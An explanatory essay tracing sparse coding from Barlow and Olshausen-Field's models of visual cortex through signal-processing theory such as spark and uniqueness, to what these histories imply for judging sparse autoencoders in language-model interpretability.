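# Lessons for neural network interpretability from sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing

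## What is sparse coding, and how did it reach language models?

Sparse coding describes data as a sum of a few elements chosen from a large set. In the 1990s, vision scientists used it to model how the brain represents images, and signal-processing researchers worked on the same mathematics to describe sounds and other recordings compactly. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, now apply it to language models. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, few of which have a clear meaning on their own. Researchers use sparse coding to rewrite this list as a sum of a few parts, which they hope will be meaningful.

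Interpretability thus inherited a problem that researchers had studied for thirty years. They had proved conditions under which the method works, recorded how it fails, and developed habits of checking its output. Anyone who wants to rely on interpretability findings has reason to ask how much of this work the field has used, and how much still applies when the signal comes from inside a language model.

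### The model

The whole subject rests on one short formula:

x ≈ Dz

Here x is the signal, a list of d numbers. For an image patch of 16 by 16 pixels, d is 256. For a layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, x is the layer's output for one token (a word or a piece of a word), and d is 512.

The dictionary D is a table with d rows and m columns. Each column, called an atom, has as many numbers as the signal, so an atom for image patches is itself a small picture. The code z holds m coefficients, one for each atom. Dz is the sum of the atoms, each multiplied by its coefficient. The sign ≈ means that this sum need not match the signal exactly.

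The code z is sparse when nearly all of its coefficients are zero. The atoms with non-zero coefficients form its support, and their number is the sparsity level, written k or L0.

A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the signal has dimensions (m > d). This leaves room for specialised atoms, so a signal that would take many general-purpose atoms to represent may take only one or two that fit it closely.

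When a dictionary has more atoms than the signal has dimensions, the same signal can be written in many ways. For example, a dictionary for signals of two numbers might have three atoms, p = (1, 0), q = (0, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The signal (3, 4) then equals both 3p + 4q and 5r, as well as infinitely many mixtures of the two. With p and q alone, 3p + 4q would be the only answer. Sparse coding selects 5r because it uses only one atom.

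The sparse code cannot be read off from the inner products, which measure how well the signal lines up with each atom. Here they are 3, 4 and 5, so all three are nonzero, although r alone accounts for the whole signal. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, concluded more generally that when atoms overlap, a sparse code uses only the atoms needed to represent the signal, so the mapping from signal to code cannot be purely linear.

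### One objective, two problems

Given a pile of signals and no dictionary, the standard approach is to look for the D and the codes that minimise a single quantity. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write it in essentially this form, added up over all signals:

‖x − Dz‖² + λR(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty R that grows as the code gets less sparse, and the number λ sets how much error one will accept for a sparser code. R is usually the L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, rather than the more obvious choice, a count of the non-zero coefficients. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that gradient descent, which improves a solution by small steps downhill, can't use the count to choose a direction because the count stays flat when a coefficient changes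 slightly. In the example above, the L1 norm is 7 for 3p + 4q and 5 for 5r, so it favours 5r, as the count does.

The atoms also need a fixed or limited length. Otherwise, doubling every atom and halving every coefficient would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of atoms in use.

This objective contains two problems. Sparse inference is finding the code of one signal when the dictionary is fixed. Dictionary learning is finding the dictionary from many signals, and it includes sparse inference because judging a trial dictionary requires finding the signals' codes under it. Papers use "sparse coding" sometimes for one problem and sometimes for both. *From Flat to Hierarchical*, a 2025 paper on extracting sparse representations, uses the term for the joint problem and identifies sparse inference as the bottleneck.

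Even the inner step is hard. Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) note in *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* that computing the best expansion of a signal in a redundant dictionary is NP-hard. No known method solves every case efficiently, so the methods people use are all shortcuts of some kind.

### From nerve impulses to dictionaries

The idea that the brain might use sparse codes is older than the algorithms. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, proposed that relays in the sensory pathways recode messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Under his simplified assumptions, this meant using as few nerve impulses as possible on average. He noted that a skilled writer can evoke a complex scene with about four words a second from a vocabulary of around 10,000, and speculated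 that the brain might represent a whole scene with very few active cells, or even one, out of a million.

Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) concluded that his original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression. The two optic nerves carry signals from a little over two million cells in the eyes, while the primary visual cortex alone has perhaps a billion neurons, so the representation gets bigger on its way into the brain. He still considered redundancy important, and held that good coding should make hidden regularities explicit. An overcomplete sparse code fits this later version better than the original, because it is longer than the signal it describes but easier to read.

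In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field turned the idea into a working algorithm. They cut patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest and solved the two problems in nested loops. The inner loop minimised the objective over the coefficients for each patch. The outer loop adjusted the atoms slightly after every 100 patches to reduce the average value of the objective, and the dictionary became stable after about 4,000 of these updates. They tried three sparsity penalties, including the L1 norm, and got qualitatively similar results.

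The learned atoms were small, localised patterns with a definite orientation, much like the stimuli that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to most strongly. Principal component analysis, which looks for mutually orthogonal directions of greatest variance, had not produced such localised patterns. Their algorithm allowed overcomplete dictionaries, but this one had 192 atoms for patches of 256 pixels, so it was not overcomplete by that count. Their 1997 paper gave particular attention to overcomplete dictionaries.

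Signal-processing researchers already had dictionaries, built by hand from wavelets and other standard waveforms, and wanted to find the codes. Matching pursuit, which Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published in 1993, picks the best-fitting atom, subtracts its contribution and repeats. Basis pursuit selects the exact decomposition with the smallest L1 norm (Chen and Donoho, 1995, *Examples of basis pursuit*). *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) gives the full account, starting from the ambiguity shown in the three-atom example.

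Two developments around 2006 brought these lines of research closer together. K-SVD was a dictionary-learning algorithm that could use matching pursuit, basis pursuit or another solver to compute the sparse codes. Compressed sensing theory described when a few measurements are enough to recover a sparse signal exactly. Nobody had yet applied such dictionary-learning methods or recovery theorems to language models.

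### Word vectors, then superposition

Sparse coding reached language through word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Faruqui and colleagues (2015) converted ordinary word vectors into longer, sparser ones. Arora and colleagues (2018) used sparse coding to separate the different senses of a word that were blended in a single vector. Yun and colleagues (2021) applied sparse coding to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They learned one dictionary for all layers of the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

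One reason to expect sparse codes inside a neural network came from trying to explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of its own neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in Korean". These directions cannot all be at right angles, since a space with n dimensions has room for only n such directions. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of directions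 *almost* at right angles can grow exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are rarely active at the same time.

They showed the effect in networks small enough to draw. One network had to store five features of different importance in two dimensions, and a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) filtered its output. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon.

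That proves superposition can happen. It is less certain that superposition explains polysemantic neurons in large language models, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far to generalise. Bricken and colleagues give a simple example of a polysemantic neuron without superposition. A network has one on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network's average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and add that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without superposition.

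If the hypothesis holds at least approximately, though, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from an overcomplete set, which is again x ≈ Dz. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) call the task of finding these directions equivalent to sparse dictionary learning, citing Olshausen and Field.

### The sparse autoencoder

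An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, in work at the AI company Conjecture, proposed a sparse version for taking features out of superposition in December 2022. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues published fuller studies within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) of the Bricken paper has an encoder, which computes the code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from it:

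Encoder: z = ReLU(W(x − c) + b)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The decoder is the old model plus a constant vector c for the part that all activations share. The encoder is new. Its matrix W has one row for each unit of the code, which researchers call a latent, and each latent corresponds to one atom. Each row of W measures how well the activation matches a pattern, the bias b shifts the result up or down, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The loss is the standard objective with an L1 penalty.

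In the three-atom example, if the rows of W are the atoms, the signal (3, 4) gives 3, 4 and 5 as before. Adding a bias of −4 to every latent and applying the ReLU leaves 0, 0 and 1. This removes the interference and keeps the right atom, but its coefficient is 1 instead of 5. Training can adjust W and b to do better, within the limits of one matrix multiplication and one ReLU.

The two 2023 designs relate W to D differently. Cunningham and colleagues made W the transpose of D because they expected the same direction to both detect and define a feature. Bricken and colleagues let the two matrices differ. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 atoms in detail.

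The classical methods run an optimisation for every signal, whereas an SAE's encoder makes one pass through fixed weights. Using one trained encoder for all signals is called amortised inference. Bricken and colleagues had tried several classical methods, but preferred what they called a "weak dictionary learning algorithm" for two reasons. An SAE scales to billions of data points, and they worried that a stronger solver might extract features that the language model itself cannot use. The first reason is clearly right as a point about engineering, but the second is a conjecture. Whether it is true matters a good deal, because an SAE solves a restricted version of the sparse coding problem. Hindupur and colleagues show that the encoder's form limits which codes it can produce, so the result need not match the full sparse coding solution.

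Early results were encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each latent from sample text, then predict from that description where the latent would be active. In early layers, their latents scored well above individual neurons and principal components on this test, but the advantage almost disappeared by the final layer. By May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues had trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, as described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

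*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes the sparse autoencoder (SAE) as the classical sparse coding template applied to network activations instead of images, audio or hand-designed features. The terminology also changed, which makes the older literature harder to search.

| Part | In vision science and signal processing | In a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
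| Signal x | Image patch or sound recording | Activation vector of one layer |
| Dictionary D | Set of basis functions or waveforms | Decoder weight matrix |
| Atom | Basis function | Decoder column, or "feature direction" |
| Code z | Coefficients | Latent activations, or "feature activations" |
| Sparse inference | An optimisation for each signal | One pass through the encoder |
| Dictionary learning | Alternating updates of codes and atoms | Gradient descent on encoder and decoder together |
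| Control of sparsity | Penalty, or a limit on the number of atoms | L1 penalty, threshold or fixed k |
| Ground truth | Known components in artificial data | The network's own features, if it has them |

Most later designs keep the decoder and change how the encoder or the loss produces sparsity. Five names come up constantly:

- ReLU SAEs are the 2023 design, which relies on the L1 penalty.
- TopK SAEs keep the k largest values for each input and set the rest to zero.
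- BatchTopK SAEs apply the same budget across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs get more than k active latents and others fewer.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent and leave values above it unchanged.
- Matryoshka SAEs train nested dictionaries of increasing size, where each smaller one must also reconstruct the input by itself.

At least one of these, JumpReLU, is an older idea. *From Flat to Hierarchical* points out that JumpReLU is a recent name for shallow hard thresholding. Researchers in a separate line of theory had already studied hard thresholding as a way to learn dictionaries with little computation.

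### Guarantees, failure modes and tests

Because they share an equation with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the older fields can offer three things, one of which is guarantees. If the activations come from some true dictionary and true sparse codes, an SAE is scientifically useful mainly if training recovers that dictionary, up to the order and scale of its atoms, rather than another that reconstructs the activations equally well. Classical theory gives conditions that guarantee recovery, and they generally require atoms that do not overlap too much. Barez and colleagues think language models probably violate this requirement.

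The training loss can look good even when the dictionary is wrong. The Conjecture researchers saw this in artificial data with twice as many true features as dimensions. When the L1 penalty was too weak, their autoencoder reconstructed the data well but missed the features that had generated it. With a suitable penalty it found them, and the suitable values spanned a factof almost ten.

That experiment used an old test, which checks whether an algorithm can recover known features from artificial data. In 1996, Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images composed of known pixels, gratings and overlapping wave patterns, and it recovered all three sets. In 2022, a one-pass autoencoder also recovered the known features, "to our slight surprise", as the Conjecture team wrote. The team then tried a small language model, whose true features nobody knows. The results differed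 enough from those on artificial data that the team asked for further experiments before drawing conclusions.

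## How well did sparse coding explain the visual cortex?

In 1996 nobody knew the true code of the visual cortex, just as nobody knows the true code of a language model today. But vision scientists could compare their dictionaries with decades of recordings from single cells. They spent much of the next two decades arguing over whether sparse coding explains what those cells do.

### The match of 1996

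The argument is mostly about simple cells, a class of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Each simple cell has a receptive field, which consists of a region of the view and the pattern of light and dark within it that drives the cell. Physiologists had established that these fields are localised, meaning they cover only a small part of the view. The fields are also oriented, so a cell that responds to a vertical edge largely ignores a horizontal one. Finally, they are bandpass, meaning a cell responds to detail of a certain fineness and much less to anything coarser or finer.

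Several groups had already trained algorithms on photographs, hoping to get filters like these, but according to Olshausen and Field, none had produced a full set with all three properties. Their algorithm did, and its training used no information about neurons. They filtered the photographs to even out coarse and fine detail, because squared error otherwise gives most of the weight to coarse structure.

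After training, they probed the model much as a physiologist probes a cell, by presenting single spots at every position and recording how each coefficient responded. The receptive fields they mapped this way looked very similar to the atoms. They were also fairly close to those of real simple cells. On average, the model's fields covered 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (an octave is a doubling) and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with roughly 1.5 octaves and a ratio of 2 for simple cells.

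Principal component analysis had failed at this, and Olshausen and Field showed that it misses edges. Its components look identical for natural photographs and for images that have the same mix of coarse and fine detail but no edges, because their phases have been scrambled.

### Other methods find the same filters

In their 1996 paper, Olshausen and Field were modest about how much this result proved. They wrote that it should not surprise anyone, since natural images contain localised, oriented structures, and that several other algorithms seemed able to produce similar results.

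In 1997 Bell and Sejnowski obtained edge filters with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Even k-means clustering produces edge filters, although it only sorts image patches into groups and represents each patch by its group's average, without adding atoms together. In *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (2013), Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill ran k-means, ICA and a third model on the same photographs and got similar edge detectors from all three. They count all of these models as sparse coding, which is fair only if the term is used fairly loosely.

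If many procedures produce edge filters from photographs, then edge filters in V1 are good evidence that the cells are adapted to natural images but do little to support any particular explanation of that adaptation.

The resemblance also weakened when experimenters used better methods to measure receptive fields. Older studies often used bars and gratings to find cells, which made it easy to miss cells with no preferred orientation. In reverse correlation, experimenters avoid this problem by showing varied patterns and then working out which ones made the cell fire. Dario Ringach published such measurements from macaque monkeys in 2002. *Are V1 Simple Cells Optimized for Visual Occlusions?* (Bornschein, Henniges and Lücke, 2013) recounts that the measured fields were more diverse than sparse coding or ICA had predicted. The biggest discrepancy was a large number of "globular" fields, small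 round blobs with no stripes, which none of the seminal models had predicted.

Changing the sparsity rule allowed sparse coding to produce a wider variety of receptive fields. In 2007 Rehn and Sommer built a network that minimised the number of active units instead of their total activity, and it learned small unoriented blobs and elongated edge detectors along with the usual striped patches. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) then reported the same variety in a more brain-like network called SAILnet. Its 1,536 units communicate in spikes, and each connection changes using only information available at that connection. The earlier algorithms required each connection to have access to the receptive fields of many other units, which real synapses almost certainly don't have.

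Zylberberg and colleagues compared the shapes of receptive fields by fitting each one with a Gabor function, a set of stripes that fades out towards the edges. The fit succeeded for only 116 of the 250 macaque fields, so the quantitative comparison covers less than half of them. SAILnet's fields spanned the whole range of shapes measured in those 116.

Zylberberg and colleagues mention that the ordinary L1 penalty also produces the same qualitative variety of fields if the dictionary is large enough, with about four times as many units as pixels. Bornschein and colleagues object that the two linear models with many globular fields both relied on a sparsity level set by hand. In one of them, the researchers picked the level that best matched the recordings. A model with a free setting like that can show that sparse coding is compatible with the data, but it has not predicted the data.

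### Is the cortex actually sparse?

Researchers can test the dictionary by comparing its elements with the receptive fields of real cells. The theory also predicts that the code is sparse, with few cells active at once, which they can check by recording from the cells.

"Sparse" can mean two things here. Population sparseness measures how few of the neurons respond to a given picture, while lifetime sparseness measures how few of the pictures a given neuron responds to. Responses can be sparse in one sense but not the other. If a hundred neurons all respond only to the same one picture in a thousand, each neuron has high lifetime sparseness, but the population response to that picture is as dense as it can be. If instead one neuron fires equally at every picture while the rest stay silent, the population response is always sparse, but that neuron's lifetime sparseness is zero.

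The same formula, from Treves and Rolls with a later refinement by Vinje and Gallant, measures both:

S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/N)

For population sparseness, r ranges over the firing rates of N neurons at one moment. For lifetime sparseness, it ranges over one neuron's rates at N moments. Four neurons firing at rates of 2, 2, 2 and 2 score 0. Rates of 4, 4, 0 and 0 score 0.67, and rates of 8, 0, 0 and 0 score 1. In interpretability, L0 measures population sparseness, and the share of tokens on which a latent is inactive measures lifetime sparseness.

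Physiologists who computed sparseness scores in V1 agreed that they were high. But the scores needed a baseline, because any neuron that responds selectively will be silent much of the time, whether or not the brain's code is optimized for sparseness. Olshausen and Field's model had already produced clearly sparse coefficients before any training. The kurtosis of the coefficients, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, was 7 with untrained, random atoms and rose to 20 with training. The untrained coefficients were sparse because sparse inference forces coefficients towards zero whatever the atoms are.

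Berkes, White and Fiser had no reference value for sparseness, so in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009) they compared V1 activity across ages. If V1 learns to be sparse, its activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience. They confirmed that this happened in a standard sparse coding model, then studied 15 ferrets aged from 29 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days. Each ferret watched scenes from a movie while 16 electrodes recorded from its V1.

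Sparseness fell with age on all three measures. The rank correlation with age was −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for the share of inactive channels. The neurons also became more dependent on one another, although under the classical argument for sparse codes they should become less dependent.

Their second test used anaesthesia. When the dictionary is overcomplete, cells must compete through their connections to settle on a sparse code. At low doses, the anaesthetic isoflurane disrupts those connections but leaves the input from the eyes mostly intact. It should therefore make the code less sparse, as weakening the connections did in the model. In three adult rats, the code instead became more sparse under anaesthesia. Berkes and colleagues concluded that V1 does not actively maximise sparseness, and that the sparseness recorded in earlier studies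 was a side effect of neurons being selective or, in many cases, an effect of the anaesthetic used.

The rat result looked easier to explain away than the ferret result. It came from only three animals, and anaesthesia lowers firing rates, which can raise the score by itself. The score doesn't change if all rates fall by the same proportion, but it rises if they fall by the same amount, as they would if neurons lost some steady background firing.

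In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) trained SAILnet, a model that adjusts each unit's firing threshold until the unit reaches a target rate. The model's settings therefore determine its final sparseness, while its initial sparseness is chosen separately. When the network began with high thresholds and strong inhibition, it was sparser than in its final state, so sparseness fell during learning, whereas sparseness rose when it began with low thresholds and weak inhibition. Both networks ended with similar sparseness, and their receptive fields matched those of macaques equally well.

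They then did the same with Olshausen and Field's original code, changing only the size of the random starting atoms. Short atoms need large coefficients, which the penalty discourages, so only the most useful units stay active and the representation starts out very sparse. It becomes less sparse as the atoms grow during training. Starting from long atoms reverses this trend.

So the ferret data do not refute sparse coding, because sparseness can also fall in a system that certainly does optimise for it. But if the theory allows sparseness to rise or fall depending on the starting state, a future study that finds it rising won't count in favour of sparse coding either. For a rise to count, someone would have to measure thresholds and inhibition at eye opening and predict the direction of change from them.

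The exchange also left the anaesthesia result unrefuted. Zylberberg and DeWeese acknowledge that it may be a problem for sparse coding models. They say the same of the growing correlations between neurons and of the behaviour of complex cells, a second major class of V1 neurons.

### Tests that could have failed

Better evidence comes from changing what the animal sees. From the 1960s onwards, experimenters raised kittens with abnormal vision and recorded how their simple cells developed. Hunt and colleagues filtered pairs of stereo photographs to imitate six of these conditions and trained their three models on the results. Nobody had designed the models to fit these experiments, so their predictions could easily have been wrong.

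| What the animal saw | What experimenters found in cats | What the main model produced |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes of one orientation | More cells for that orientation, and more that respond to both eyes | The same changes |
| Horizontal stripes in one eye, vertical in the other | Far fewer two-eyed cells; each eye favours its own orientation | The same pattern, but a smaller effect: 31% one-eyed cells, against 17% with normal input |
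| Nothing through one eye | Almost no cells for the closed eye | No cell that preferred the closed eye |
| One eye at a time, in alternation | 55% to 91% one-eyed cells in different studies | 89% one-eyed cells |
| One eye closed, but some normal vision | Both eyes keep cells, few of them two-eyed | Substantial recovery with 10% normal input, equal shares at 40% |
| Misaligned views in the two eyes | About 80% one-eyed cells | Mostly one-eyed cells, 2% strongly two-eyed |

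These results support the claim that V1 adapts to the statistics of its input, and they are much stronger evidence than the finding that filters learned from normal photographs resemble V1 receptive fields. They do much less to distinguish between kinds of sparse coding, because k-means and ICA passed nearly all the same tests. The one clear difference came with partial closure, where the closed eye's recovery was much weaker in the ICA model. Hunt and colleagues suspect that this is because their ICA model was not overcomplete and had half as many receptive fields.

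For the two stripe conditions, Hunt and colleagues also had to mix in 10% normal images, because the receptive fields lost their structure without them. They suggest that the normal images may stand in for wiring that exists before the eyes open, but say that this needs further work.

They also proposed an experiment whose outcome nobody knew, which was to raise animals on sparse white noise, where most pixels are close to grey and a few are very bright or dark. The models predict that these animals would develop tiny receptive fields with little or no orientation, even if half of what they see is natural scenery. Ordinary Gaussian noise should have a much weaker effect. The idea that V1 adapts to its input would, alone, give no particular reason to expect that difference.

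*Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) tested the code instead of the dictionary. A cell's classical receptive field is the region where a stimulus on its own changes the cell's response. A stimulus outside this region has no effect alone, but it can change the response to a stimulus inside. In end-stopping, for instance, a cell's response to a bar grows as the bar gets longer, then drops once the bar extends past the receptive field.

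Sparse coding offers an explanation for this. While the bar is short, the cell's atom describes it better than any other single atom. Once the bar is long, other atoms describe it better, and the cells with those atoms suppress the first cell. Zhu and Rozell learned a dictionary from natural images and simulated a network in which units with overlapping atoms inhibit each other. They then repeated the physiologists' experiments on 72 of its units. With the same settings throughout, the network showed end-stopping, suppression by large gratings, and several other effects that researchers had usually explained with separate models.

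The model reproduces the pattern of these effects better than their size. V1 cells respond best to larger stimuli at low contrast than at high contrast. In one study, the preferred stimulus was on average 2.3 times as large at low contrast, compared with 1.16 times in the model. Laying a second grating across a faint first one cut the response of cat cells to 11% of its original value on average, but cut the response of the model's units only to 59%.

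The match also depended on stopping the computation early. Zhu and Rozell gave the network 25 small steps for each stimulus. When they let it run until it had solved the optimisation problem, an unrealistically large share of units became completely inactive. Perhaps the cortex also stops before it reaches an exact solution, but the number of steps is one more setting that happened to give a good fit. A rival model based on predictive coding, in which units pass on the errors of a prediction, reproduces nearly all the same effects.

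Zhu and Rozell point out that filtering the input through the classical receptive field and applying a threshold is not enough to explain these responses. The ReLU encoder in a standard sparse autoencoder (SAE) is also a filter followed by a threshold. Its latents can influence each other's weights during training, but they don't compete to represent a given input, so the standard SAE leaves out the part of sparse coding that did best in this test.

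### When parts hide each other

All the models so far assume that an image is a sum of its parts. This assumption fails when objects overlap. Where one branch crosses another, the nearer one hides the one behind it.

To test how much this matters, Bornschein and colleagues compared two models that differed only in how they combined atoms. One added them, while the other took the value of the strongest active atom at each pixel, to roughly imitate one object covering another. Both models used coefficients that were either on or off and estimated the sparsity level from the images, so nobody could tune it to fit the recordings.

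The occlusion model learned many more globular fields than the additive one. Recordings from macaques, ferrets and mice showed somewhat fewer globular fields than the occlusion model predicted, but far more than the additive models predicted. The occlusion model also needed only four or five atoms for a typical patch, compared with seven or eight for the additive model.

Their explanation is that two striped patches crossing at right angles, when added together and scaled down, look roughly like a blob. An additive model can therefore build blobs out of stripes and doesn't need a blob atom. In the occlusion model, no combination of stripes makes a blob, so the model has to learn a blob atom. If this explanation is right, the same images can produce a dictionary with or without blobs, depending on the rule for combining atoms.

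An SAE decoder also relies on the additive assumption. If a language model combines some of its features in another way, the SAE will still find atoms that sum to roughly the right activation. Those atoms may be easy to interpret, and nothing in the dictionary would show that the assumption was wrong.

Reconstruction error would not necessarily show it either. On four example patches, standard sparse coding had normalised errors of 0.08 to 0.12, compared with 0.42 to 0.63 for the occlusion model. Much of that gap comes from restricting coefficients to on or off, since the additive model with the same restriction also did badly (0.37 to 0.47). Yet standard sparse coding was the worst at picking out the visible parts. It used many atoms that were only loosely connected to edges in the picture, while the occlusion model's atoms usually lined up with actual edges.

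The results also depended on data preparation. Changing the filter that stands in for processing before the cortex changed both the share of globular fields and the shapes of the striped ones. The occlusion model still performed better in every variant, so the comparison between models is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### The other 85%

Suppose sparse coding explained simple cells perfectly. How much of V1 would that be?

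In *What the other 85% of V1 is doing*, Olshausen estimates how much of V1 is unexplained, using a calculation that he and Field also put forward in a 2005 paper. Physiologists had studied perhaps 40% of the kinds of cells in V1, and for those, the standard models explained 30% to 40% of the variance in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying the two gives 12% to 16%, which leaves about 85% of the area's function unexplained. The estimate is rough and applies to receptive-field models in general, but it came from one of the people with the most reason to be optimistic.

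The first factor is included because of biased sampling, the first of five problems Olshausen lists in a set of lecture slides. Electrodes pick up neurons with large electrical spikes more easily than others, and experimenters looking for responses to bars and gratings tend to keep the cells that respond to them. The textbook simple cell is partly a product of that selection. The second and third problems on his list are biased stimuli and biased theories.

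Later recordings with less selection of neurons support this worry. Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* describes an analysis of Allen Brain Observatory data on 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex. Fewer than 10% fit the textbook model. About two-thirds of the others responded reliably but in more specialised ways, and the rest did not respond reliably to anything in the experiment.

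SAE papers similarly tend to show the latents that have a clear meaning, and readers judge the whole dictionary by those. The variance explained that papers usually report does not correct that impression. It is also easier to achieve a high value than on Olshausen's measure, because a model of V1 has to predict a cell's response from the picture, while an SAE only has to reconstruct its input. The 65% that Templeton and colleagues reported for their SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet is therefore not comparable with the 30% to 40% in V1, and it does not mean that anyone understands 65% of what that layer does.

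### What a plausible latent is worth

An interpretability researcher who finds an SAE latent for Korean text is roughly where Olshausen and Field were in 1996, except that they could compare their atoms with recorded cells. Researchers usually judge a latent by whether a person or a language model can describe what it responds to. Quite different methods may well find latents that meet this standard, because text is full of languages, topics and formats, just as photographs are full of edges. A latent that responds to Korean text is some evidence that the activations carry information about Korean. Before treating it as evidence that the network uses this atom as a unit, or that superposition is real, a researcher would at least want to know that k-means, ICA and a dictionary of random atoms do worse on the same activations.

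A low L0 is even weaker evidence, because the penalty or the value of k produces it, just as the inference step produced sparse activity with Olshausen and Field's random atoms. It is informative only when compared with a reference value, such as the L0 that the same SAE needs to reach the same reconstruction error on an untrained network. Even then, the Berkes exchange suggests that little can be concluded from how L0 changes over a language model's training unless someone has first worked out what the theory predicts when training starts from that untrained network.

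Interpretability researchers could copy the rearing experiments more directly than any other part of this history, and the work would be far easier with a small language model than with kittens. They could train two copies of the model, one on ordinary text and one on text in which, say, Korean appears only in recipes. Before looking at either model's SAE dictionary, they would write down which atoms should disappear, merge or change direction. If k-means on the activations finds the same changes, the experiment confirms that the network adapts to its data, which was already known, but doesn't strengthen the case for the SAE's particular atoms.

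## When does a signal have only one sparse explanation?

Even if a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learned exactly the right dictionary, with one atom for each feature the network uses, including Korean text, its latents could still mislead. An activation vector might have two equally sparse codes under that dictionary, only one of which contains the Korean atom. We could not then tell from the activation alone whether the network represented Korean. Signal-processing researchers often worked with hand-built dictionaries, so they could take the dictionary as known and ask when a signal has only one sparse code.

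### Three atoms in the plane

Take the atoms a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (0.8, 0.6), and the signal (1, 1). Here are two of its codes:

(1, 1) = a₁ + a₂

(1, 1) = 0.25a₂ + 1.25a₃

Both codes use two atoms, so we can't choose between them by counting atoms. The L1 norm is 2 for a₁ + a₂ and 1.5 for 0.25a₂ + 1.25a₃, so the L1 penalty favours the code with a₃. If the signal came from a₁ and a₂, that code is wrong even though it reconstructs the signal perfectly.

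The ambiguity exists because some atoms cancel when weighted and added: 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂ − a₃ = 0. Adding any multiple of these weights to a code leaves the signal unchanged. Whenever two different codes give the same signal, the difference between them is a set of weights that cancels in this way, so the theory is mostly about the smallest number of atoms that can cancel.

### Spark

*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) starts its review of the theory with the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Atoms are linearly dependent if some weighted sum of them equals zero without all the weights being zero. The three-atom dictionary has a spark of 3 because its three atoms are linearly dependent but no two of them lie on the same line.

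If a signal has a code with fewer atoms than half the spark, that code is the sparsest one, and no other code is equally sparse. The proof takes two lines:

- If Dz = Dz′ for two different codes, then D(z − z′) = 0, so z − z′ has at least as many non-zero entries as the spark.
- It cannot have more than z and z′ have together, so if z has fewer than half the spark, z′ has more than half.

In the three-atom dictionary, half the spark is 1.5. A one-atom code is therefore guaranteed to be the signal's unique sparsest code, but a two-atom code may not be, as with (1, 1).

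Bruckstein and colleagues call this result elementary yet quite surprising. Finding the sparsest code means searching through an enormous number of combinations, and normally one could only check that no small change improves a candidate. With this result, anyone who knows the spark can count the atoms in a candidate and, if there are few enough, know that it is sparser than every alternative.

The spark can also be large. If the entries of a dictionary are drawn independently from a normal distribution, its spark is d + 1 with probability 1, however many atoms it has. With 768 dimensions, every code of up to 384 atoms would then be unique, and 384 is far more atoms than any SAE needs.

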